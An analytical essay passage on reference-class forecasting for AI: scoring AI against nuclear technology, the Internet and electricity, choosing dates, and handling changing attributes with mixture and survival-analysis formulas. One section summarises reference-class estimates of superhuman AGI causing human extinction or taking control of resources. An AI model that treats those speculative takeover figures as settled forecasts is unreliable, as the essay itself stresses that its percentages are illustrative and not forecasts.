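Barriers also explain most of the rise from 11 to 45 percent, but their share depends on the order of the changes. Raising barriers first in the 2015 coding moves the result from 11 to 27 percent. Raising physical assets then brings it to 34 percent, and raising risk to 0.5 brings it to 45. In the reverse order, risk adds only 2 points and barriers add 23. Averaged over all six possible orders, barriers contribute about 19 of the 34 points, physical assets about 8 and risk about 6.

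Published codings disagree on the attribute that matters most in this example. A coder who followed Makrehchi on barriers to entry and entered 0 would get a forecast of 23 percent instead of 45. But Makrehchi also expects economies of scale to keep AI production concentrated while its use spreads widely. A coder who took that as the evidence about competing in development would enter 1.

The same issue arises for transformative AI. If it could be built on ordinary hardware instead of in huge data centres, barriers and physical assets would both score 0, and the forecast would fall from 54 to 15 percent, close to the figure for the AI of 2015. That 39-point drop is much larger than the 9 points by which the original transformative coding exceeds the 2025 frontier. The label "transformative AI" alone therefore omits the assumption that matters most, which is the hardware it needs.

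### Why the percentages are not forecasts

All of the probability in this example comes from one nuclear treaty, so if we remove nuclear technology, every coding gives 0 percent. Removing the Internet instead raises the forecast for the 2025 frontier from 45 to 67 percent. Even if the four technologies were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate, given one success in four, would run from about 1 to 81 percent.

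Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and also because the technologies differ from one another. Nuclear technology is probably on the list partly because its treaty and inspectorate worked well enough for people to want to copy them. A list chosen this way, rather than at random, is likely to overstate how often such treaties happen.

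The forecast also depends on how the past technologies are scored. Vermeer scores the Internet as having controllable physical assets and encryption products as not having them, although both run on computer hardware. If the Internet were scored the same way as encryption products, the figure for the 2025 frontier would rise from 45 to 54 percent, the same as for transformative AI in the original example.

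The list of attributes may also leave out the one that mattered most. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Suppose we add "mutual vulnerability between the leading powers" as a fifth attribute and, among the past technologies, give a 1 only to nuclear technology. The forecast for the 2025 frontier is then 29 percent if AI scores 0 on this attribute and 62 percent if it scores 1.

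Finally, the outcome needs a precise definition. Vermeer deliberately treats genetic engineering separately from biological weapons, which are prohibited internationally. A forecaster who asked about any treaty restricting military use and counted biological weapons as part of genetic engineering would change that technology's outcome from 0 to 1. With AI's coding unchanged, the forecast for the 2025 frontier would rise from 45 to 57 percent.

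With so few cases, the example can show which scores a forecaster should check most carefully. It can't show how likely a treaty is.

### Reference classes for superhuman AGI

In a larger exercise, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for what might happen after superhuman AGI arrives, including the chance that it would cause human extinction within fifty years. Although he did not score AI on shared attributes, two of his classes correspond roughly to different versions of AI. One treats future AI as more of what exists now, and the other treats it as a new and more intelligent species.

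| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| More intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% |

For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff used a public database of incidents going back to 1982. He counted the people AI systems had killed, and in some versions he also counted indirect deaths or people AI had helped to repress. He then fitted several standard probability distributions to the counts and calculated how likely a year with eight billion deaths would be under each one.

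Nine of his twelve versions gave a probability of zero. The other three used a Pareto distribution, which allows for very rare events that are far larger than typical ones, and gave annual probabilities between about 2 and 10 in 100,000. The average of all twelve is about 1.4 in 100,000 a year, or 0.07 percent over fifty years. It is above zero only because three versions used the Pareto distribution.

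Freitas-Groff thinks AI had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and that fewer than ten is a more reasonable count. None of his distributions passed a test of fit to the data. He considers this reference class uninformative about extinction and expects it to understate the danger from more powerful systems.

For the species class, he asked how many other species died out after a more intelligent one appeared. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If superhuman AGI is to humans as humans were to those animals, this suggests a 50 percent chance of extinction. But humans may be exceptional. As far as he knows, the other seven species of great ape have not driven anything to extinction, so the average across all eight is 50 divided by 8, or about 6 percent. Across roughly 450 species of primate, the average is 0.11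 percent. He also included mammals that people introduced to islands, because these too bring sudden new capabilities. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

Humans caused these extinctions over thousands of years, so he then had to adjust the figures to cover fifty years of AGI. If AGI acts no faster than a biological species, almost nothing happens in the first fifty years, so he multiplied the human-based figures by zero. If its speed depends on how much computation it performs, it could fit the equivalent of all human history into that time, so he left the figures unchanged. He gave the two assumptions equal weight. His summary gives a resulting mean of 6.7 percent, but the detailed section on species gives 8.2 percent.

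Even within the species class, the forecast therefore depends on which AI is meant. The estimate from megafauna is 450 times as high if AGI resembles humans as if it resembles an average primate. Disease, hunting and the other causes of past extinctions may also have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff has no strong view but leans towards thinking the class's risk estimates are too low, because AGI might be far more intelligent in absolute terms. He also notes that humans, unlike the megafauna, may get to design the newcomer.

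### How much of the gap comes from the averaging

Extinction is about 93 times as likely in the species class as in the class of current systems if we compare arithmetic means, but less than four times as likely if we compare geometric means. A few large estimates can dominate an arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean multiplies the odds and takes a root, so very small estimates pull it down strongly. The two means for the species class are so far apart because it contains both large and very small estimates.

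A geometric mean is normally lower than the arithmetic mean, but for current AI systems it is twice the arithmetic mean because the two treat zeros differently. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate. The arithmetic mean in his summary keeps the zeros. Replacing them in both gives an arithmetic mean of about 0.16 percent, slightly above the geometric mean.

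Forecasters disagree about which mean to use. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts, one who thinks an event has a 10 percent chance and one who thinks it has a 1 percent chance. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2 percent, while averaging their probabilities, which the article prefers, gives 5.5 percent.

The arithmetic mean seems right when the estimates depend on competing assumptions and only one of them can be true. If there is an even chance that the correct figure is 10 percent or 1 percent, the overall probability is 5.5 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining the judgments of several well-informed people, because someone who gives an extreme answer may know something the others don't. Most of Freitas-Groff's estimates depend on competing assumptions about whether AGI will act at biological speed or much faster, and whether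 it will resemble humans or a more ordinary primate. So the arithmetic means are probably better to compare, but they depend heavily on how much weight he gave each assumption. If he had been certain that AGI would act at biological speed, the species class would have given a figure close to zero.

Assuming a more advanced version of AI doesn't always produce a more dramatic forecast. Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of resources superhuman AI would control after fifty years. He extrapolated forecasts of how much work current technology could automate and got results ranging from 52 to 69 percent of the economy. The species class gave a mean of 6 percent of resources. He considers the economic extrapolations naive, and automating work is not the same as controlling resources. Still, the class based on current AI gave a higher figure for control than the species class did, despite giving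 a lower one for extinction.

### When the referent hardly matters

Sometimes a forecaster can leave open which version of AI is meant without much effect on the forecast. One such case uses the same scores as the treaty example but asks whether researchers will agree to suspend part of their own work. Among the four analogues, only genetic engineering had a widely observed voluntary moratorium, so it now gets a 1 and the others get 0. The weighted base rates are 11 percent for AI as deployed in 2015, 11 percent for the 2025 frontier and 13 percent for transformative AI. They are close because genetic engineering has about the same share of the total weight under all three codings.

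A forecast can be wrong even if it barely changes when AI is coded differently. Vermeer points out that a 2023 call for an AI moratorium went unheeded, even by many of the people who signed it, and he thinks another would probably fail unless people first agreed about the risks. Agreement about risks is not one of the four attributes in the example, so none of the three results accounts for it.

How AI is coded doesn't change the forecast if all the analogues had the same outcome. None of the four technologies has caused human extinction, so the formula gives a probability of 0 however closely AI resembles each of them. That forecast is too confident, because surviving four technologies doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive a fifth.

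Freitas-Groff deals with this problem in another of his classes, which covers past inventions that might have seemed capable of wiping out humanity. He starts as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). With nine categories of such inventions, that is 5 percent. The result depends on his starting assumption and how many categories he counts, but not on whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or the Internet.

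The choice of AI version also matters less if the versions differ only on an attribute that doesn't predict the outcome. In the treaty example, the 2025 frontier and transformative AI differ only on risk. If risk has no effect on whether states sign the treaty, the forecaster should leave it out, and both codings then give 45 percent. The frontier's forecast stays at 45 percent because its risk score of 0.5 was equally far from every analogue's score, so including risk had reduced all four weights by the same proportion.

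Four cases are too few to show whether risk belongs in the list. Freitas-Groff's extinction data offer a clearer example, in which the suddenness of human arrival seems to predict the outcome. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent of the megafauna died out, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster who relies on these cases should consider carefully how suddenly the AI in question would arrive, and can safely ignore whether it is dual use.

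## At what point in its history should a past technology be coded?

The past technologies that forecasters compare with AI have changed too, so their scores also depend on the date chosen. In Vermeer's table, only the Internet's barriers ("decreasing over time") and the genetic engineering column (as of the 1975 Asilomar Conference) reflect this. Some of the other entries would also have been different in another decade. Encryption products get a "yes" for dual use, but before the 1970s hardly anyone outside government had a use for them. The Internet's "no" for risks fits its early years best, since worries about attacks on critical infrastructure came much later. The Internet column therefore seems to combine a risk score for its early years with a barriers score that covers its whole history.

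The barriers to building nuclear weapons have fallen as well. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) estimates that separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The wartime teams tried centrifuges and gave up on them, but after the war small teams got them to work with fairly minor changes. The centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Vermeer writes that dozens of countries could now make or acquire nuclear weapons, though only ten have done so.

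### Changing the dates in the treaty example

In the treaty example, AI at the 2025 frontier scores 0.5 on risk and 1 on dual use, barriers and physical assets, which gives a weighted base rate of 45 percent. The next table keeps AI's scores fixed and changes one score of one past technology at a time.

| Change | Period it describes | Weighted base rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mixed | 45% |
| Internet: barriers from 0.5 to 1 | Early years | 40% |
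| Internet: barriers from 0.5 to 0 | Today | 50% |
| Encryption products: dual use from 1 to 0 | Before the 1970s | 48% |
| Genetic engineering: dual use from 0 to 1 | Today | 41% |
| Nuclear technology: barriers from 1 to 0.5 | Today | 37% |

If the Internet's barriers are coded as 1, it is 0.5 away from AI, the same distance as nuclear technology, so the two get equal weight. Coding them as 0 increases the distance to 1.5 and cuts the Internet's weight to 0.354, half that of nuclear technology. The forecast then rises because the Internet, which had no treaty, counts for less.

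These changes are smaller than most of the changes from coding AI differently. The largest comes from coding nuclear technology, the only one of the four technologies with a treaty, at a different point in its history.

Suppose a coder describes all four technologies as they are today. The Internet now scores 1 on risk and 0 on barriers, genetic engineering scores 1 on dual use, and nuclear technology scores 0.5 on barriers. The forecast for transformative AI then falls from 54 percent to 36 percent, the same as for the 2025 frontier. The two codings of AI differ only on risk, and all four past technologies now have the same risk score, so risk no longer makes AI more similar to one of them than to another.

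A coder could describe every past technology in its mature form, when it was as old as AI is now, or at AI's current stage of development.

### Electric motors in American factories

The rules can produce very different codings of electricity. According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories around 1900. Electric motors had overtaken steam by 1920 and provided about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

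David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factories were slow to get the larger gains from electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, heavy shafts and belts carried power from the engine to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept this equipment and used each motor to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Factories then no longer needed walls strong enough to hold up the shafts, and managers could arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

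To get these gains, an owner usually had to replace a factory that still worked. This rarely paid until electricity became cheaper during the First World War and investment picked up in the 1920s. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. David and Wright attribute part of this acceleration to changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended.

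If one of the attributes is "large effect on productivity", electricity scores "no" in 1900 and "yes" in 1929. AI's measured effect on productivity has so far been small, so the AI that firms use today looks much more like the electricity of 1900 than like electricity in its mature form.

Paul David had been making this kind of comparison for computers since 1989, when many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. He and Wright estimated that computers had spread through the American economy by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through its factories at the start of the twentieth century. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) argues that changes on this scale usually take decades, because they also require new skills, buildings, laws and forms of organisation. People who watch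 only the most exciting part of a new technology can easily overestimate how far the whole change has progressed.

David and Wright think the match shows that people were giving up on computers too early, but not that a productivity boom had to come or that computers would spread at the same speed as electric motors. Britain started building its national grid later than the United States built its regional networks, but by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power to about the same extent as American ones. Countries that adopt a technology later can avoid some of the leader's mistakes, so a coder who matches by stage also has to say which country's history the stage comes from.

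Stages are also much easier to identify afterwards. We call the electricity of 1900 "early" because we know that motors later took over. A coder in 1900 could have counted motors but couldn't have known what share they would eventually reach, just as nobody now knows how widely AI will eventually be used. It is safer to define a stage by something people could observe at the time, such as the first sale to a business, the first use in war or the share of factories that have installed the technology.

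### When did AI start?

Matching by age is less objective than the simple subtraction makes it seem, because AI has several plausible starting dates. A workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name in 1956, a deep learning system won an important image recognition contest in 2012, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The table shows which year of each past technology corresponds to AI in 2026. The starting dates are the first use in a factory for electric motors, the discovery of fission for nuclear technology, and the publication of the basic protocol for the Internet.

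| Start of AI | Age in 2026 | Electric motors (1884) | Nuclear technology (1938) | Internet (1974) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1954 | 2008 | 2044 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1898 | 1952 | 1988 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1888 | 1942 | 1978 |

If AI started in 2022, the matching year for nuclear technology is 1942, three years before the first bomb. If it started in 2012, the match is 1952, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb but no international agency carried out nuclear inspections. If it started in 1956, the match is 2008, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was forty years old. The 1956 start would also make the Internet's matching year 2044, so a coder would have to predict the Internet's future to use it as a precedent.

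The starting dates of past technologies are disputed too. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) starts the era of electrification in 1894. It starts the era of information technology in 1971, although a mainframe computer had already predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Both dates mark when the technology reached 1 percent adoption in the median sector of the economy. A rule like this treats every technology alike, but anyone applying it to AI would still have to decide whether a bank's old fraud detection software counts as AI.

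Even if everyone agreed on the starting dates, technologies of the same age could be at very different stages. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic explosion. Seven years after a factory first used an electric motor, steam still drove most American machinery, and it continued to for many years.

### Nuclear technology before the bomb

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often compare the two at similar stages of development. The early nuclear studies in Hatz's review often cover 1938 to 1945. Physicists knew then that a bomb was possible in theory, much as AI researchers now expect far more powerful systems. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the people who set up the first nuclear institutions were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers are now about the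 future of AI.

Ord has other reasons for choosing this period. The people involved knew from the start how important the bomb would be, so their decisions show how people plan for a technology they know will be important. All five of the major powers he considers tried to build one, which lets him compare their results. He also lists important differences from AI: the world was at war, the technology was a weapon, and governments ran the projects.

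His history shows how quickly a technology can move from one stage to another. In the six years before news of fission became public, only two physicists are known to have thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Within about a week of the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each worked out that one might be possible. A coding of nuclear technology made in December 1938 would have been out of date by February 1939.

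Barriers can also be hard to score so early. The American project spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three. A coder who looked only at the early spending would have entered "low barriers". Many of the scientists suspected that separating enough uranium would take an impossibly large industrial effort. It proved possible, but the effort was as large as they expected, so their estimates would have been a much better basis for the score than the budget.

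The chosen year can change the outcome as well as the scores. The treaty example has no deadline, so nuclear technology counts as a case with a treaty. Suppose the question is instead whether AI will have such a treaty within ten years. If a coder matches today's AI to nuclear technology in 1940, there was no treaty by 1950, so nuclear technology gets a 0 and the forecast falls to 0 percent. If the coder uses 1960 instead, the 1968 treaty falls within the ten years and nuclear technology keeps its 1. When a question has a deadline, the coder should follow each past case for the same length of time to calculate the base rate.

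### Uses that nobody foresaw

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave a more general reason why early codings go wrong. He told the Stanford University News Service that new technologies "come into the world in a very primitive condition" and that people do not yet understand all their properties. The laser was at first a special kind of light beam, but people kept finding new uses for it over the next thirty years. The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* lists other inventions, including the telephone, the transistor and the electronic computer, for which leading scientists and businesspeople failed to foresee later uses and markets. Rosenberg also said that a technology's success may depend on other inventions that don't exist yet.

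A coder who scored the laser in its first years would probably have entered "no" for "general purpose". By the late 1990s, some economists had listed the laser as a general-purpose technology, alongside steam and electricity. David and Wright thought such lists were getting too long, but the laser's score would still have changed a great deal.

Anyone who compares AI with past technologies in their infancy has to decide whether to code only what people knew at the time. If they do, many young technologies will look alike, with few uses and small effects, and the weights will hardly distinguish between them. If they add the uses that people found later, they will be coding past technologies with a kind of knowledge that nobody has about AI.

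Choosing technologies by how they looked in their infancy also changes which ones belong on the list. All four technologies in Vermeer's table succeeded, but Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. To estimate how often a promising young technology transforms the economy, a forecaster would need to include the promising ones that failed, though few people write histories of those.

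### Coding with hindsight

Hindsight is an old problem in research on the spread of innovations. Tornatzky and Klein (1982), in *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, reviewed 75 articles on how an innovation's characteristics affect its adoption, and compared the articles' methods with those of an ideal study. One flaw they raised was that researchers measured the characteristics after people had adopted the innovation. A farmer who has grown a new kind of maize for five years may call it easy to grow because he has had that much practice. Researchers who survey such farmers only then will find that farmers adopt crops that are easy to grow, even if the maize looked difficult to everyone at the start.

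The score for nuclear technology's controllable physical assets may have the same flaw. Today a coder can point to inspectors, export rules and decades of experience in tracking uranium and plutonium. Much of that exists because of the treaty and the institutions around it, so using the score to predict treaties is partly circular. In the 1960s, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Röhrlich makes a similar point about the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. People now describe that line as clear for nuclear technology and blurred for AI, but states had to negotiate it, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where it was.

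Hindsight can distort a forecast in either direction. Suppose a coder scores nuclear technology as a well-informed person might have in 1940. Uranium was hard to get in some countries, but low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control it permanently, so physical assets get 0.5 instead of 1. That change alone lowers the forecast for the 2025 frontier from 45 to 37 percent. But scientists in 1940 also disagreed about whether a bomb was practical, so risk might get 0.5 as well. That change alone would raise the forecast to 54 percent, because AI also scores 0.5 on risk. With both changes, the forecast is 45 percent again, but errors from hindsight may not cancel in other cases.

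Later research can also change what people believe about a mature technology. David and Wright attribute much of the American productivity boom of the 1920s to electric power. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electrification. Someone coding whether electricity had a "large effect on productivity" might have entered a confident "yes" in 1999 but "in some countries" after 2014. Both entries describe electricity at the same date, so the coding sheet needs to record the coding date for past technologies too.

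The best protection against hindsight is to score a past technology from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. For the Internet, a coder could use a 1994 report by the US National Research Council. Vermeer's summary of the issues anticipated in the report includes intellectual property, ethics, pricing and regulation, but not threats to human safety. That supports a "no" for risk as people saw it in 1994. The coder would still have chosen the Internet because it became important, but the scores wouldn't depend on what happened after 1994.

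### Choosing a rule

Mature forms of past technologies suit forecasts about where AI will end up, such as how much of the economy's work it will eventually do. The coder should then describe a mature AI as well. Its scores will be projections, while those for electricity in 1929 are based on records, so the sheet should mark which scores are projections.

Age is useful mainly when the question is how long something takes. Electric motors provided half of the power for American machinery about 35 years after their first use in a factory. To apply this to AI, a forecaster should count from a similar event, such as the first business use of the kind of AI in question. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop would compare the start of a research field with the start of commercial use.

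For most other forecasts with a deadline in the next few years, matching by stage is probably best. If the coder describes AI as it will be when it brings about the outcome, it is natural to describe each past technology as it was shortly before its own outcome. For a treaty, that means nuclear technology in the mid-1960s, and for a voluntary pause in research, genetic engineering just before the 1974 moratorium.

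A technology that never had the outcome can't be coded as of the year just before it. Nobody signed a treaty limiting which states could have encryption, for example. A reasonable substitute is the time when governments had the most reason to consider such a treaty. For encryption this might be the early 1990s, when the United States still restricted exports and businesses had begun to need strong encryption. Another coder could defend a different year, so it is worth calculating the forecast with both.

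Whichever rule the coder chooses, AI and the past technologies should normally be coded at similar stages. If a coder compares transformative AI with the electricity of 1900, "large effect on the economy" will separate them, but only because the AI is at a later stage. Comparing today's AI with the electricity of 1929 causes the same problem in reverse.

Comparing technologies at different stages can make sense. Legislators who vote on an AI law in 2027 will probably think of nuclear weapons as they know them now, not as physicists imagined them in 1939, so a coder who wants to predict the vote could compare the AI of 2027 with mature nuclear technology. Someone who asks whether governments will prepare for transformative AI *before* it exists could instead compare a projected AI with nuclear technology between 1938 and 1945, because the people who worried about the bomb then were also acting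 on a projection. The coder should write the reason next to the dates, or a colleague may take the mismatch for a mistake and correct it.

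## How can a forecast use a coding that is expected to change?

Even after choosing the dates, a forecaster may not know what AI's scores will be. Someone asking in December 2026 whether a treaty will limit which states may hold advanced AI can't tell whether building such AI in 2036 will take huge data centres or ordinary computers. In the treaty example, the forecast for transformative AI is 54 percent if barriers and controllable physical assets both score 1, and 15 percent if both score 0. A coding sheet can deal with this uncertainty in five ways.

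| Representation | What it needs | What it leaves out | Forecast in the treaty example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dated score | A date and a best guess | How sure the coder is | 54% if both scores are 1 |
| Range | The lowest and highest plausible scores | Which scores are more likely | 15% to 54% |
| Path over time | A score for every year | Other ways the scores might change | 37% if both fall to 0 halfway through a decade |
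| Named scenarios | A full coding for each scenario | How likely each scenario is | 54% in one, 15% in the other |
| Probability distribution | A probability for each possible coding | The reasons for the probabilities | 34% at even odds |

### Scores, ranges and scenarios

One dated score is enough when an attribute changes slowly or the described date is near. Hardly anyone doubts that AI will still have civilian and military uses in 2036, so dual use can simply be scored 1. Barriers are harder to score. A compromise score of 0.5 could mean that the barriers will be moderate, that they are equally likely to be high or low, or that people disagree about them. Risk got 0.5 in the coding of the 2025 frontier because people disagree about it.

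A range shows uncertainty about a score, and most people find it easier to name the lowest and highest plausible scores than to choose probabilities. But calculating the forecast only at the two ends can wrongly suggest that the score makes no difference. Suppose the question is whether governments will leave AI's technical standards to private bodies. Vermeer describes how the United States government paid for much of the early Internet, privatised its main network in 1995 and deliberately passed control of the standards to private organisations. If only the Internet gets a 1 for this outcome, and AI scores 1 on everything except barriers, the forecast is 19 percent whether AI scores 0 or 1 on barriers. If AI scores 0.5, the forecast is 26 percent, because the Internet also scores 0.5 on barriers.

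Vermeer's conclusions about AI amount to a scenario coding. He thinks the nuclear model fits better if AI turns out to be dangerous, costly and controllable, and he names other models for other cases. He gives no probabilities for these scenarios. Policymakers may not need any, since he advises them to watch how AI develops and be ready to adapt, but a forecaster has to give a number before it is clear which scenario will come true.

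Vermeer's three scenarios leave gaps, so adding probabilities to them would not be enough. None of them covers a dangerous AI that is expensive to build but depends on nothing governments can control, a case for which the treaty example gives 38 percent. The minimal-risk scenario doesn't specify barriers or physical assets, so the forecast for a dual-use AI could be anything from 11 to 34 percent, depending on how a coder fills those in.

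### Averaging forecasts instead of scores

With a full coding and a probability for each scenario, the forecaster can combine them:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | z) P(z)

Y is the outcome, here a treaty, and z is one possible future coding of AI. P(z) is the probability that AI will have that coding at the described date. P(Y | z), which comes from the similarity weights, is the probability of the outcome if AI has that coding. The sum covers every possible coding, so the codings must not overlap and their probabilities must add up to 1.

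Suppose barriers and physical assets will either both stay at 1 or both fall to 0, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The forecast is then 0.5 × 53.9 + 0.5 × 14.9 = 34.4, or about 34 percent.

A forecast could average the scores before calculating distances. Barriers and physical assets would then both score 0.5. Nuclear technology and encryption products would be at distance 1, with a weight of 0.5 each. The Internet would be at distance 1.5, with a weight of 0.354, and genetic engineering at distance 2, with a weight of 0.25. Nuclear technology would have 31 percent of the total weight.

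The results differ because weights don't change in proportion to scores. Nuclear technology has a weight of 1 if AI stays costly and controllable and 0.25 if it becomes neither, so its average weight is 0.625, but the averaged coding gives it a weight of 0.5. The Internet's average weight is 0.265, and the averaged coding raises it to 0.354 because the Internet's own score for barriers is 0.5.

The first answer is right because the forecaster expects one of two kinds of AI, and neither is half costly and half controllable. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AI stays costly and controllable in 500, and about 270 of those have a treaty. In the other 500, AI becomes neither costly nor controllable, and about 75 have a treaty. That makes about 34 percent of all the futures. The 31 percent figure would be right for a forecaster who expected moderate barriers and partial control.

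An error of three points hardly matters in such a rough example, but the error can be larger. If each point of distance divides the weight by four instead of two, averaging the forecasts gives 43 percent and averaging the scores gives 36 percent. On the question about private standards, the forecast is 19 percent if AI stays costly and controllable and 11 percent if it becomes neither, so averaging the two forecasts at even odds gives 15 percent. Averaging the scores first gives 22 percent, which is higher than the forecast for either kind of AI.

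Barriers and physical assets don't have to change together. If barriers fall while the assets stay controllable, the treaty forecast is 27 percent. If barriers stay high while the assets stop being controllable, a case Vermeer's scenarios leave out, it is 38 percent. When all four combinations are equally likely, the overall forecast is still about 34 percent. The odds between the two original codings matter more. Moving ten points of probability to the costly, controllable coding adds about four points to the forecast.

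Karger and colleagues asked economists for both parts of the formula. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and 47 percent to moderate progress, which leaves 39 percent for slow progress. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the economists' median forecasts of annual growth for 2050 were 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario, 2.8 percent in the moderate one and 2 percent in the slow one. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 2.6 percent, close to the 2.5 percent the economists forecast without assuming a scenario.

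The same check works for the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists forecasts for 2050 of 55, 57 and 59.2 percent in the three scenarios. Their weighted average is 57.6 percent, and the economists' overall forecast was 58. Small differences are not a concern, because the formula is exact only for averages, not medians. Forecasters who use analogues could run this check too, by writing down an overall forecast before they work through the scenarios.

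### Scores that change before the outcome

A treaty could come in any year, and AI's scores may differ from year to year. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they predict how long a patient will live from measurements that keep changing, such as blood pressure. They call such a measurement a time-varying covariate, and they call the study of how long an event takes to happen survival analysis.

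The main quantity in survival analysis is the hazard. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, define it as the probability per unit of time that the event happens in the next moment, given the patient's history so far. In the most widely used model, which the statistician David Cox introduced, it has this form:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(βX(t))

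Here λ(t) is the hazard at time t, X(t) is the covariate at that time, β is the strength of its effect, and λ₀(t) is the hazard when the covariate is 0. The hazard in 2030 therefore depends on the score in 2030.

To apply this to the treaty example, let X be 1 while AI is costly and controllable and 0 once it is neither. The example has no deadline, so we assume that 54 and 15 percent are the chances of a treaty within ten years if X never changes. A hazard of 0.0775 a year gives the first figure, because 1 − e^(−10 × 0.0775) is 54 percent, and a hazard of 0.0161 a year gives the second. If AI changes partway through the decade, we add up the hazards for the years before and after.

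| Years before X falls from 1 to 0 | Total hazard | Chance of a treaty within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.284 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.468 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.652 | 48% |

A coder who scored only the final year would get 15 percent in every row, and one who scored only the first year would get 54 percent.

To use the hazard, a forecaster also needs a forecast of the attributes. In *Landmarking 2.0*, Putter and van Houwelingen (2021) write that a Cox model with a changing covariate helps people understand biology but is "useless in predicting the future", because it requires the covariate's future values, which are not yet known. One solution is to model the paths the covariate might take and average the predictions over them. A simpler one is to put the covariate's expected value into the hazard formula. Putter and van Houwelingen expect this to be accurate when the covariate doesn't vary too much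 and neither its effect nor the baseline hazard is too large.

The treaty example doesn't meet those conditions, because X can fall from 1 to 0 and the hazard is 4.8 times as high when X is 1 as when it is 0. If AI is equally likely to have either score for the whole decade, averaging over the two paths gives 34 percent, as before, while putting the expected score of 0.5 into the formula gives 30 percent. Putter and van Houwelingen re-estimate the model's coefficients to suit the expected values, but four past technologies are too few for that.

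Some medical forecasts also use a sum like the mixture formula. *Review for Dynamic Prediction in Clinical Survival Analysis* (He, 2023) describes a method that combines the predictions of several models, weighting each model by its probability given the patient's record so far. A patient's weights can change as new measurements arrive. Similarly, a forecaster who sees one newcomer after another catch up with the leading developers should raise the probability of low barriers.

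### When regulation changes the attributes that predict it

Statisticians distinguish between external and internal covariates. An external covariate follows the same course whether or not the event happens. For example, air pollution may bring on a patient's asthma attack, but the attack has no effect on the pollution. He's formal condition, with X(t) as the covariate's history up to time t and T as the time of the event, is:

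P(X(t) | X(s), T ≥ s) = P(X(t) | X(s), T = s) for s ≤ t

In words, learning that the event happened at time s doesn't change what we should expect of the covariate afterwards. An internal covariate doesn't meet this condition. Blood pressure is internal when the event is death, because doctors can measure it only while the patient is alive. More generally, the event influences an internal covariate's later path (Smith, Christodouleas and Hwang, 2019, *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data*).

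If the outcome is a treaty on AI, controllable physical assets are an internal attribute, because inspections under the treaty would probably lead to registers of chips and data centres. A coder who describes AI in 2036 must therefore say whether the coding assumes a treaty by then. In the mixture formula, z should describe AI before any treaty. Otherwise the forecast is circular, like one that uses nuclear technology's present-day score.

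Earlier and weaker regulation can change the attributes too. In Vermeer's account of nuclear policy, governments both raised and lowered barriers before they signed the treaty of 1968. An American law of 1946 helped keep barriers high by prohibiting the sharing of information on the industrial use of atomic energy with other countries. The Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953, spread nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use. Vermeer thinks it probably helped weapons spread faster, although important parts of today's controls also came out of it. A forecaster who projects AI's barriers only from chip prices and algorithmic efficiency would miss such changes.

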